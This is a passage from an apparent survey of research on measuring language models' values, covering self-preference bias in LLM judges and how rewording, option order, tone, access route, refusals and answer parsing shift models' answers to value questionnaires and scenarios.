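The researchers read examples and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model under study supplied one. o3 approved the response because the course contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories was a failure of factual accuracy. A labeller deciding whether the response expresses honesty would likewise have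 to decide whether the omission counts against it.

The rule for combining the judges' verdicts affected the results even more than the choice of judge did. When a majority vote decided what counted as a violation, all five OpenAI models broke the rules on 9.7% of the most divisive requests. That figure rose to 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

### Labelling by a model of the same family

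Researchers often use a labelling model from the same developer as the model under study. Anthropic had Claude models label Claude's conversations in both of its large studies. In the study of value conflicts, Claude 4 Opus named the distinctive values of twelve models, including itself and four other Claude models.

A labelling model may favour writing like its own, which would matter most for flattering labels such as "honesty" or "intellectual integrity". Suppose a model labels 100 of its own responses and 100 from another model, and 40 in each set express honesty. If it finds all of those but also wrongly marks honesty in 15% of its own remaining responses and 10% of the other model's, it will report honesty in 49% of its own responses and 46% of the other model's.

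One argument for using a related model as the labeller is that it can interpret the behaviour more accurately. A Claude labeller might correctly label a certain kind of hedge in Claude's writing as real doubt, where another model would label it as only politeness. The two models' labels would then differ because Claude's were more accurate.

Most of the recent evidence concerns judgments of quality, where a preference is easier to define. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose the better of two responses. Comparing how often a judge picks its own family's responses with how often it picks the others' is a misleading measure of bias, because its own family may write better responses. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi not at all, but the results correlated at 0.95 with the families' general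 ability.

Awuni and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. Counting a tie as half a win, Yi's responses won 49.7% of the time when Yi was the judge and 42.1% when the other three model families judged, a self-preference of 7.6 points. All four families showed a self-preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Awuni and colleagues also tested whether familiarity could explain the effect of model family. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it reads, and the judges found their own family's writing about twice as predictable, piece by piece, as other families'. After the researchers accounted for this, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. A bias toward familiar prose could explain the fall, but a judge may also find a text predictable because it has qualities that the judge rightly values. The researchers acknowledge this and do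 not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect.

The extra support did not shrink once the calculation included human verdicts on the same pairs. It should have shrunk if it reflected real insight into quality, so the result counts against that defence. The test is not decisive, because the two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.48 and the analysis used only the pairs on which they agreed.

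Being from the same family also doesn't seem to make models label values much more alike. In the Russian study, two models from the same family had error patterns about as similar (0.63 on a scale where 1 is identical) as two models from different families (0.62). Similarly, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that every pair of labelling models, including pairs from the same family, gave conflicting safety labels to 10 to 20% of the samples.

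The closest parallel to a value checklist is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), where twelve models judged whether responses met single yes/no criteria. For criteria that a response failed, the researchers compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own responses with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio of these two rates is 1 when a judge has no self-preference. Most judges had ratios above 1 on a programming test whose answers can be checked by running the code, so even objective criteria did not prevent the bias.

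Self-preference varied by model on a medical test with more subjective criteria. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it gave its own responses more than 4 extra points out of 100. Two Llama models had ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, meaning they judged their own responses more harshly than others', and two Claude models had ratios slightly below 1. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. Value labels such as "warmth" resemble the communication criteria. The reference verdicts came from a vote among five models, so they may contain errors that those models share.

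In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names reduced this effect by only about 8%, so the judges were evidently responding to the text of the answers.

Other studies found no clear sign of such a preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for answers from three models. Any family effects were at most 0.04 standard deviations and could be explained by chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, reports no strong sign that leading models were more lenient toward their own families. Self-preference evidently varies with the judge and the task, so researchers can't assume that it is present or that it is absent.

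The effect of a labeller's preference for certain writing styles also depends on which models the researcher compares. All three models in Anthropic's 2026 study were Claude models, so a preference for Claude's general style would raise all their scores by similar amounts and largely cancel out when they were compared. But the labeller, Sonnet 4.6, was one of the three, and a preference for its own writing would still skew the comparison. The differences between the three models were small enough for even a modest preference to matter.

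If Claude 4 Opus favours Claude models in general when labelling, that would affect the main result of the twelve-model comparison, that Claude models stand out for ethical responsibility. Simple favouritism probably doesn't explain all of this result, because Claude 4 Opus also credited OpenAI's models with professional and technical excellence, which is just as flattering.

### Do stronger labelling models help?

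More capable models make fewer plain recognition errors. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model in the Russian study, also had low rates of most of the common confusions. In the study of rituals, the smallest models reported many features that were not there, and the larger ones had a better balance of false and missed labels. But even the best model was less reliable than the human coders on synchronised singing, which the coders had found easy to agree on.

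Self-preference does not clearly decline with capability. In Awuni's study, the family preference averaged 6.7 points for large judges and 4.6 for small ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on Pombal's programming test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it had the highest self-preference ratio, about 20. The ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because a judge that rarely passes other models' faulty code can have a high ratio while making few errors. GPT-5's faulty code may also have been harder to judge. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and in the fourth, the easiest, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures. On a separate instruction-following test, more reasoning before the verdict did not reduce self-preference.

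GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models were the newest in that comparison, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which may well be more accurate and less biased. But even excellent labellers can disagree on questions such as whether omitting evolution from a science course is dishonest, because "dishonest" has no agreed definition.

Strict definitions like those of Rakshit and colleagues help with this part of the problem. Under their definition, advice to try something new counts as stimulation only if its purpose is excitement or challenge. Without that rule, a labeller could reasonably apply the label to any suggestion of a new hobby.

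## How rewording a direct value question changes the answer

A researcher who asks the model under study a survey question and records which option it picks does not need a labeller. This removes labelling errors, but the measurement depends entirely on one word, letter or number, which small changes to the question can alter.

### Forcing a choice

Surveys written for people rely on respondents picking an option, which language models often don't do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed this with the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to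 authoritarian.

Röttger's team gave ten models the propositions and the options without requiring them to choose one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked a single option only 75.8% of the time, and four of the ten never did. The researchers read 100 of the responses that didn't pick a single option. In 95% the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63% it argued for both sides, and 6% were outright refusals.

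Ten of the twelve earlier studies that the team reviewed used prompts that push a model to choose an option, but these prompts don't work consistently. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions to pick an option but stopped complying when the prompt added "or I will lose my job", while the GPT-4 models ignored nearly every version. Comparing forced answers therefore leaves out the models that don't comply and records positions that many of the others would not have taken in an ordinary conversation.

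Alarming findings can depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, had GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or in another. It reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for the same eleven countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time.

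Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely created the preferences. That is plausible, but the neutral answers don't settle the question either. "No preference" is the obviously acceptable answer when a model is asked whose life is worth more, and a model could give it even if nationality would influence its choice when it had to pick. The format that allows a neutral answer measures what the model endorses, while the forced choice measures which way it leans when it can't stay neutral. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, whereas *Utility Engineering* fitted curves to the choices, so the sizes of the preferences in the two studies are not comparable.

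Models often give neutral answers when they have the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to direct questions about their preferences, and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The study excluded these answers because ties make it hard to rank values, so its rankings reflect at most about half of any model's answers.

### Paraphrases and answer formats

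Röttger's team also tested ten wordings of the request that came before each proposition, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". They used the two models that complied best with forced choice, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, at temperature 0, so random sampling should explain little of any difference. The compass gives an economic score, where lower means further left, and a social score, where lower means more libertarian. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5 from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both moves were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

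Rewording the prompt also changed answers to individual propositions. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when it asked for its "view". GPT-3.5's answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's on 14. A proposition was counted if even one of the ten wordings reversed the answer, so the share of all answers that changed was smaller.

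Despite these shifts, both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the test, citing research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. These results support claims about a model's general lean but not about its exact coordinates. Even the lean may partly depend on the questionnaires' shared format. When Röttger's team asked for short opinion pieces instead of multiple-choice answers, the two models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the propositions, and never switched the other way.

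Khan and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without changing the questions' wording. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the four answers or asked for the answer's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of countries' average answers. One step between the four answers is 0.33 on this scale, so a shift of 0.114 occurs if about a third of a model's answers move one step in the same direction.

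The comparison with countries makes the models look somewhat less stable than they are, because a country's figure averages many people's answers, while a single model's answer can only move in whole steps. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much people's answers would change if a survey's layout changed in the same way. The comparison is still the right one for a researcher who wants to say which country a model resembles, because a change in layout can alter that conclusion.

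In a second experiment, the same team had models rate pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied whether the model rated the letters together or separately, the number of points on the scale, the model's role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), and whether it had to give reasons first. Testing each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions gave 24 tests, 14 of which showed a statistically significant shift at the 5% level. The largest shift came from asking for reasons. Some of these changes affect more than the wording, since a career coach may reasonably look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does.

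Later researchers have mostly accepted that such answers are noisy. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites the results as a reason to rely less on multiple-choice opinion questions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Shen and others found three ways of measuring a model's values to be similarly fragile, including free text and the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

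Other evidence suggests that models' answers are partly stable. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in eleven languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but they stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The study also cites work by Moore and others, who found larger models fairly consistent across paraphrases, though less so on controversial topics. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in specific circumstances, and they do not regard survey evaluations as fundamentally invalid.

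### Tone

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, studied a change that leaves the question and its options untouched. They placed twelve models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries along two axes, one from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Answers to ten survey questions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life and how justifiable abortion is, determine the position on the map.

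Each model answered every question under 30 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. These combined three tones (standard, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". To measure random variation separately, the researchers also had each model answer a single version ten times.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, more than the 1.7 units between Mistral and GPT-4o under the standard tone and comparable to distances between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both alternative tones pushed models toward self-expression and secular values, so the effect is a systematic bias. It would not cancel out in a comparison of Mistral and Qwen, because Mistral moved much further.

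The "combative" prompts are doubtful examples of rewording. Despite the name, they are not hostile, and one reads "Answer the following survey question directly and decisively." A person told to answer that way might well choose 9 instead of 7, so part of the shift may come from following the instruction. The shift still undermines the idea that a model has one fixed position on the map, since a researcher could easily write either version of the prompt. But it is weaker evidence of instability than a changed answer to two questions that mean the same thing.

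Every version also told the model to answer as some kind of human being, so the answers may show how the model portrays an average person rather than which values it would express as an assistant. The descriptions of that human being were not quite equivalent either. One was "a world citizen", who might reasonably take less pride in their nationality than an average person.

Nguyen and Ahmad also report a high rate of what they call sign flips. They count any change from the model's first answer, even from 7 to 8 on the ten-point scale, so a sign flip need not be a switch from approval to disapproval. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 points, which fits small changes better than reversals.

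The paper also describes the 25 prompts as disagreeing with Claude's most common answer, which cannot be right. If only five of the 30 answers had matched the most common one, there would have been at least six different answers, with a standard deviation of at least 1.7. The first prompt must have produced a less common answer, so Claude's other answers may have agreed with one another much more than the 86% flip rate suggests.

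### Comparing noise with the differences between models

To judge whether a model's answer to a question says anything distinctive about that model, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical differences between models. Of the 120 combinations of model and question, 117 had enough usable answers. Of these, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, and the median ratio was 0.87. Newer or larger models did not always give more consistent answers. For example, GPT-4o had a median ratio of 1.14, compared with 0.00 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

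Whether a question passes depends partly on how the formula combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 across repeats, 0.4 across prompts and 0.6 between models. Adding the first two gives 0.7, and dividing by 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.17, so the question fails. But if the two sources of noise are independent, their variances should be added instead. The combined standard deviation is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the ratio is 0.83, so the question passes.

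Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this alternative and defend the sum as a conservative upper bound on the noise. An upper bound is conservative for showing that an answer is reliable, because it makes reliability harder to establish. But the paper's main claim is that answers are unreliable, which the upper bound makes easier to show. Applying the square-root formula to their published figures leaves about 37 of the 117 ratios (32%) above 1. That is still a large share, though several ratios are so close to 1 that rounding could change the count.

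For GPT-4o, the sum may also count some noise twice. The open models answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0, so differences between their answers come from the prompts. GPT-4o answered them at its default setting, which includes random sampling, so its spread across prompts already contains some of the variation that the formula adds again as spread across repeats. Claude's ratios are probably too low, because the way the researchers ran it made its spread across repeats zero for every question.

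The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study. If all twelve gave nearly the same answer to a question, the spread between models would be tiny and even slight noise would produce a high ratio. Adding one model whose answers differ sharply from the rest would lower the ratio for every other model, even though their answers would be no more consistent than before.

A high ratio means that a single answer may be unreliable, but an average over many prompts can be much more precise. If a model's answers have a spread of 0.5 across prompts, the average over 30 independently chosen prompts has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small compared with a spread of 0.6 between models. But Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts came in three groups of ten, and the prompts in each group shared a tone. Averaging over the ten descriptions of the respondent in a group reduces the effect of any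 one description but not the effect of the tone.

The broad result held, as it did with the political compass. Under the standard tone, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, including those from Chinese developers. Nguyen and Ahmad accept this lean and question only the precision of the coordinates.

### Option order

A model under study that chooses between "A" and "B" can have the same position bias as a labelling model. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means swapping the options in half of the trials and averaging the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that averaging can make a model that ignores the options look balanced. The invented example below shows three models choosing between security and autonomy.

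| Model's behaviour | Picks security when it is option A | Picks security when it is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers security | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "B" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 40 answers to each dilemma from every model, half with the two options in one order and half with them reversed. When the choice was between fairness and the greatest total benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, a behaviour they call position lock. Its answers average to exactly 50% for each value, the same as those of a model that weighed the two values and chose each half the time, although Claude may not have responded to the content at all.

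The researchers measure how one-sided a model's choices are with an index that is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always picks the same side of each. A low score normally suggests that a model is undecided, but it can also occur when a model keeps choosing the same letter after the options are swapped. Opus scored 0.34 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.06. Opus gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek did so on all 18. A model choosing at random would do this on about six dilemmas, so the evidence that the models favoured a letter is clear for DeepSeek and fairly good for Opus. Claude Sonnet 5 did it on nine and could simply have been undecided.

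*Utility Engineering* interprets always picking one letter more favourably, as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. If so, the average of 50% across the two orders is correct. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the sum rose to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum fell to $1,000, it chose the car. The model's answers evidently depended on the options, and it defaulted to a letter only when they were close in value.

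The study also found that averaging over both orders made its statistical model better at predicting other choices. This is weaker support, because removing a letter bias should improve predictions whatever caused the bias.

Indifference is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek. When Won and colleagues let it reason before answering, its locked dilemmas fell from 18 to four and its index rose to 0.63, equivalent to picking the same side about 82% of the time. A model that was indifferent in all 18 dilemmas should not have shown such clear preferences, unless the reasoning created them. Won and colleagues leave that possibility open and do not treat the answers given after reasoning as the model's true values. They argue only that an average near 50% can't be interpreted without checking how often the letter stayed the same.

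Position lock can also make a real preference look weaker without hiding it completely. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all comparisons, but in 83% of those where it chose the same description in both orders.

Some studies find almost no effect of order. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict, and the position of a response made a negligible difference. However, that result pools all 17 models, which cancels out opposite position preferences. In the data for *Utility Engineering*, for instance, GPT-4o tended to fall back on "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on "B". Position lock may also be less common in newer models. When Won and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in English, it was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas.

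### Access route and language

The way a researcher connects to a model can change its answers even if the question stays the same. Won and colleagues first ran the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own system prompt, and then through the company's API, which does not. Opus's index rose from 0.34 to 0.66, and its locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7. Letting Opus reason reduced the locked dilemmas to 4 but left the index about the same, at 0.64.

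Between the first two routes, the share of Opus's answers that picked a given side changed by an average of 31 percentage points per dilemma, and its majority choice reversed on four of the 18 dilemmas. Two batches of 40 answers from a model equally likely to pick either side would differ by about nine points by chance. GPT-5.5's answers changed by less than one point between the first two routes but by 25 points with a third.

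To test whether a system prompt could cause such shifts, the researchers added a typical AI agent system prompt when querying the models through the programming interface. This moved Opus's choices by 17 points and Sonnet's by 13. But Opus still did not answer as it had through the command-line program, so the exact cause of that difference remains unknown.

Translating the dilemmas from Korean into English shifted the eight tested models' answers by 15 to 26 points on average, and each model's majority choice reversed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Here too, some comparisons between models stayed the same. Opus gave less one-sided answers than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in both languages and through every access route.

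### Refusals and failed parsing

Refusals leave gaps in the data that are rarely random. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, gave none on national pride. Answers to such questions account for much of the distance between countries on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off the map because counting refusals as zero variation would have made them look perfectly reliable.

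Partial refusals are harder to notice. Suppose a model would rate the justifiability of abortion at 9 under half of the prompts and 5 under the other half, but refuses whenever its rating would be 5. The recorded average is 9 instead of 7, and the answers look consistent. Mistral gave usable answers to the questions on God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts, so part of its large shift between tones may come from which answers were missing.

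Refusals can also change how models rank when the question format changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites research by Merzlyakova and others in which this happened to a ranking of models by gender bias when the questions switched between multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad initially asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the survey's original question, "How important is God in your life?" That wording had the highest median noise-to-signal ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they restored the original, the ratio fell to 0.95 and the question ranked sixth.

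Whether a model refuses to choose may depend on how it is accessed. Opus declined in 10.3% of trials through the API but never through the command-line program. When it declined, it often explained that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. Adding the system prompt for agents to the API reduced its refusals from 85 in 720 trials to zero.

Finally, the parser, the software that extracts the answer, can record a refusal as a choice. Won and colleagues' first parser accepted any "A" or "B" that appeared in a response. On a dilemma between pleasure and discipline, Claude Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of 40 trials, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The parser recorded a letter from these replies as Haiku's choice, which made Haiku look locked on that dilemma. Counting only responses that began with "A" or "B" removed the false lock.

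A parsing error can also make a decisive model look undecided. In the same project, a parsing error gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an index of 0.11, which rose to 0.80 when the researchers collected the answers again. They caught the error only because they had stored the model's full responses as well as the extracted letters. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that a milder version of this problem caused GPT-4o's high noise, since their parser may have treated different phrasings of the same number as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

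## Whether scenarios and free text give steadier results

A researcher can ask a model what it values, or describe a situation and record what the model decides or recommends. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) uses both methods with 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One question asks how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. In the scenario version, a parent writes that their 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The grandparents want the parent to call this wrong, the other parent wants to support the son, and the parent writing asks what to do.

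Scenarios leave fewer gaps in the data. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 15% of the direct questions, but a labelling model could assign a position on the survey's scale to all 715 pieces of advice. Scenarios might also produce steadier answers, because concrete facts make the answer depend less on how the model interprets a word such as "justifiable". Few studies have tested this by rewording the prompts.

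### Decisions under reworded instructions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that represent different Schwartz values. Ten models answered these questions and a standard questionnaire, which asks how closely 40 short descriptions of people match the respondent. Five language models each rewrote the instructions for both tasks, leaving the situations and descriptions unchanged.

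The researchers measured sensitivity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across the five versions divided by the mean. It averaged 9.3% for questionnaire scores and 2.5% for the share of decisions that favoured each value. When the instructions told models to pick the action that best fits a named value, or to act as a person who holds it, the figures were 1.8% and 1.7%.

However, the questionnaire scores are based on far less data than the scenario results. Each value's questionnaire score averages about 40 answers (four descriptions, ten runs each), while each value is an option in 6,000 of the scenario questions. A model that picked every answer at random would have a coefficient of about 8% on the questionnaire and 2% on the scenarios, so the amount of data alone could produce a gap of this size. The models weren't guessing, since the four models that had to pick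 the action for a named value were right 89% of the time. But the low coefficient shows only that a profile built from thousands of decisions barely changes, and many individual decisions could still have changed and cancelled each other out.

The rewritten questionnaire instructions also differed in meaning. One version was about the model's "personality", another was about its reasoning patterns, and a third was an instruction to answer as an individual reflecting on their internal state. Some of the 9.3% may therefore be due to the change in meaning. But the questionnaire was quite steady across languages, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between each model's value scores in English and Chinese.

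### Language, temperature and reasoning

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep the same ranking when the language or temperature changes. It used 224 short situations, each with two defensible options, to place twenty models on two cultural axes, obedient to emancipative and sacred to secular. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. The English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90 on the first axis and 0.79 on the second, and the rankings at the two temperatures correlated at 0.97 and 0.99. A separate check on five models did not compare rankings, but found that letting a model reason first left 90 to 97% of its choices unchanged.

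The team's earlier study, from 2025, used brief questions without a detailed situation. It found that one model's answers in two languages often differed more than two models' answers in the same language. Didenko and colleagues mainly credit the scenarios for the improvement. They may be right, but the new study also changed the models, the languages and the cultural theory behind the questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scenarios. The new study also used a single prompt template, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

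### Paraphrases and open-ended answers

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of the same question, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and related questions on the same topic. Their inconsistency measure is 0 if the answers never change and about 0.46 if a model's yes/no answers flip completely.

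Large models were at least as consistent as human participants across paraphrases and related questions. On related questions, Llama 3's inconsistency averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people, but it varied by topic and was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some inconsistency across related questions is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

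Models were generally somewhat less consistent in free-text answers than in multiple-choice ones. Part of the difference may come from labelling errors, because Llama 3 labelled which side each free-text answer took, and its mistakes counted as inconsistency.

Later work supports the finding on paraphrases, at least for one large model. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Paraphrasing the prompt significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries in 3 of 30 tests, where chance would produce one or two. Röttger's, Khan's and Nguyen's teams found larger shifts, but in older models or after changes to the answer format or tone, which a paraphrase does not normally change.

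### Stable rankings and shifting levels

In the invented example below, three models choose between autonomy and security, first when advising a user and then when acting on the user's behalf.

| Model | Chooses autonomy as adviser | Chooses autonomy as agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 20% |

Every model's level falls by 20 points between the two roles, but the ranking stays the same, so the rank correlation is 1. A researcher can safely report that A favours autonomy more than B does, but B prefers autonomy to security in only one of the roles.

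Rank stability also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If B and C had scored 41% and 40%, a two-point change in either score could swap their ranks.

GYROval shows large differences between roles. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. DeepSeek v3.2's share of emancipative choices varied by only 7 points across the four roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 46.

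Because models reacted so differently, their rankings changed from role to role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, but T-Lite ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. The average correlation between rankings in different roles was 0.65 on that axis and 0.35 on the other. However, each role had its own set of situations, so even perfectly stable models would have produced correlations of only about 0.80 and 0.56.

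Trhlik and colleagues found a similar mixture when models chose between outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing an AI from being shut down. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. The correlation is high partly because the outcomes differ so much that nearly any model will rank a cure for Alzheimer's above a debt.

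The strength of one preference relative to another was much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this variation is probably estimation error, because a ratio becomes unstable when either preference is close to zero.

### One model, several profiles

Different methods can each give steady results and still disagree about the same model. In Huang, Qin and colleagues' data, models' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly (0.32) with their decisions. The correlation for people was 0.41, so this mismatch is not unique to models.

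*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compared direct questions with scenarios on three small open models. All three appeared more secular and more supportive of self-expression in the scenarios. The researchers think scenarios reveal preferences that direct questions obscure. When the models answered direct questions as a person from a given country, Llama refused up to 30% of the time, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10.

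But Dang and colleagues also changed how they recorded answers. In the scenarios, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "A" and "B", which gives a result even if the model would have refused to answer. This change may partly explain the different placement.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same 5,144 situations for three tasks. Models rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote their own. The researchers then ranked Schwartz's ten values for each model and task. Across models, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free text and 0.50 between choices and free text. Free text was almost uncorrelated with a standard questionnaire (0.04).

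Labelling may explain part of this pattern. The profiles from ratings and choices use the same value labels for the same ready-made responses, so they share any labelling errors. Free text needs new labels, and these depended heavily on the labeller. One automatic method found no value in 47% of the free-text responses, while the other four found none in 3 to 4%. Three human annotators labelled 200 of the responses, and their agreement (kappa) was about 0.42.

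Even so, changing the labelling method barely affected how models ranked on an overall consistency score, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. That score also includes the agreement between a model's ratings and choices, which is the same for every labeller. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that the stable ranking is therefore little evidence that the labels are right.

### Steady answers to the wrong question

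An answer can stay the same across prompt wordings because something other than the intended value determines it. In one of the Reddit questions, a separated parent is upset that their three-year-old will meet the father's new partner without the discussion the parents had agreed on. The answer options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the child's fun at the visit, or remind the father of family traditions. Most advisers would probably propose the meeting whatever their values, and rewording the instructions would not change that.

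Questions like this may be why the ten models' decision profiles correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. The average profile of 47 human participants matched the models' just as closely. The models may share the same priorities, but questions with one obviously sensible answer would also produce correlations this high.

A model's tendency to choose the option in a particular position can also look like a stable value. In GYROval, the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 situations where the researchers could identify it automatically, and each situation always listed its options in the same order. A model that favoured second options would therefore rank high on these values in both languages and at both temperatures. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records don't describe the sample or give the size of any effect.

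Turning a survey question into a scenario can change its subject. Dang's team replaced a question about the importance of religion with one about whether a company should swap religious holidays for elective ones. A devout employee whose faith has no official holidays might well support the change. The team tested the scenarios by giving both kinds of question to 65 people in Vietnam, and the answers were significantly correlated on six of ten topics. The correlation was 0.65 for the importance of God but only 0.20 for happiness. For trust, one of the six, it was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust in others apparently chose the trusting option less often.

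Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, tested whether people who hold a value identify more with texts labelled with it. Participants rated how similar each text was to their own thoughts and filled in a values questionnaire. A text labelled "benevolence", for example, should get higher similarity ratings from people who score high on benevolence. Only 5% of the items sampled from one earlier dataset and 10% from another passed this test. GPT-4o did little better when asked to write responses that expressed particular values, with a success rate of 11.25%.

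The test is demanding because a kind response may appeal to everyone, which would not distinguish benevolent people from others. It is also noisy. With about 46 raters per response, the researchers found 549 links between responses and values that met their criteria, when chance alone would produce roughly 220.

### Details that justify a different answer

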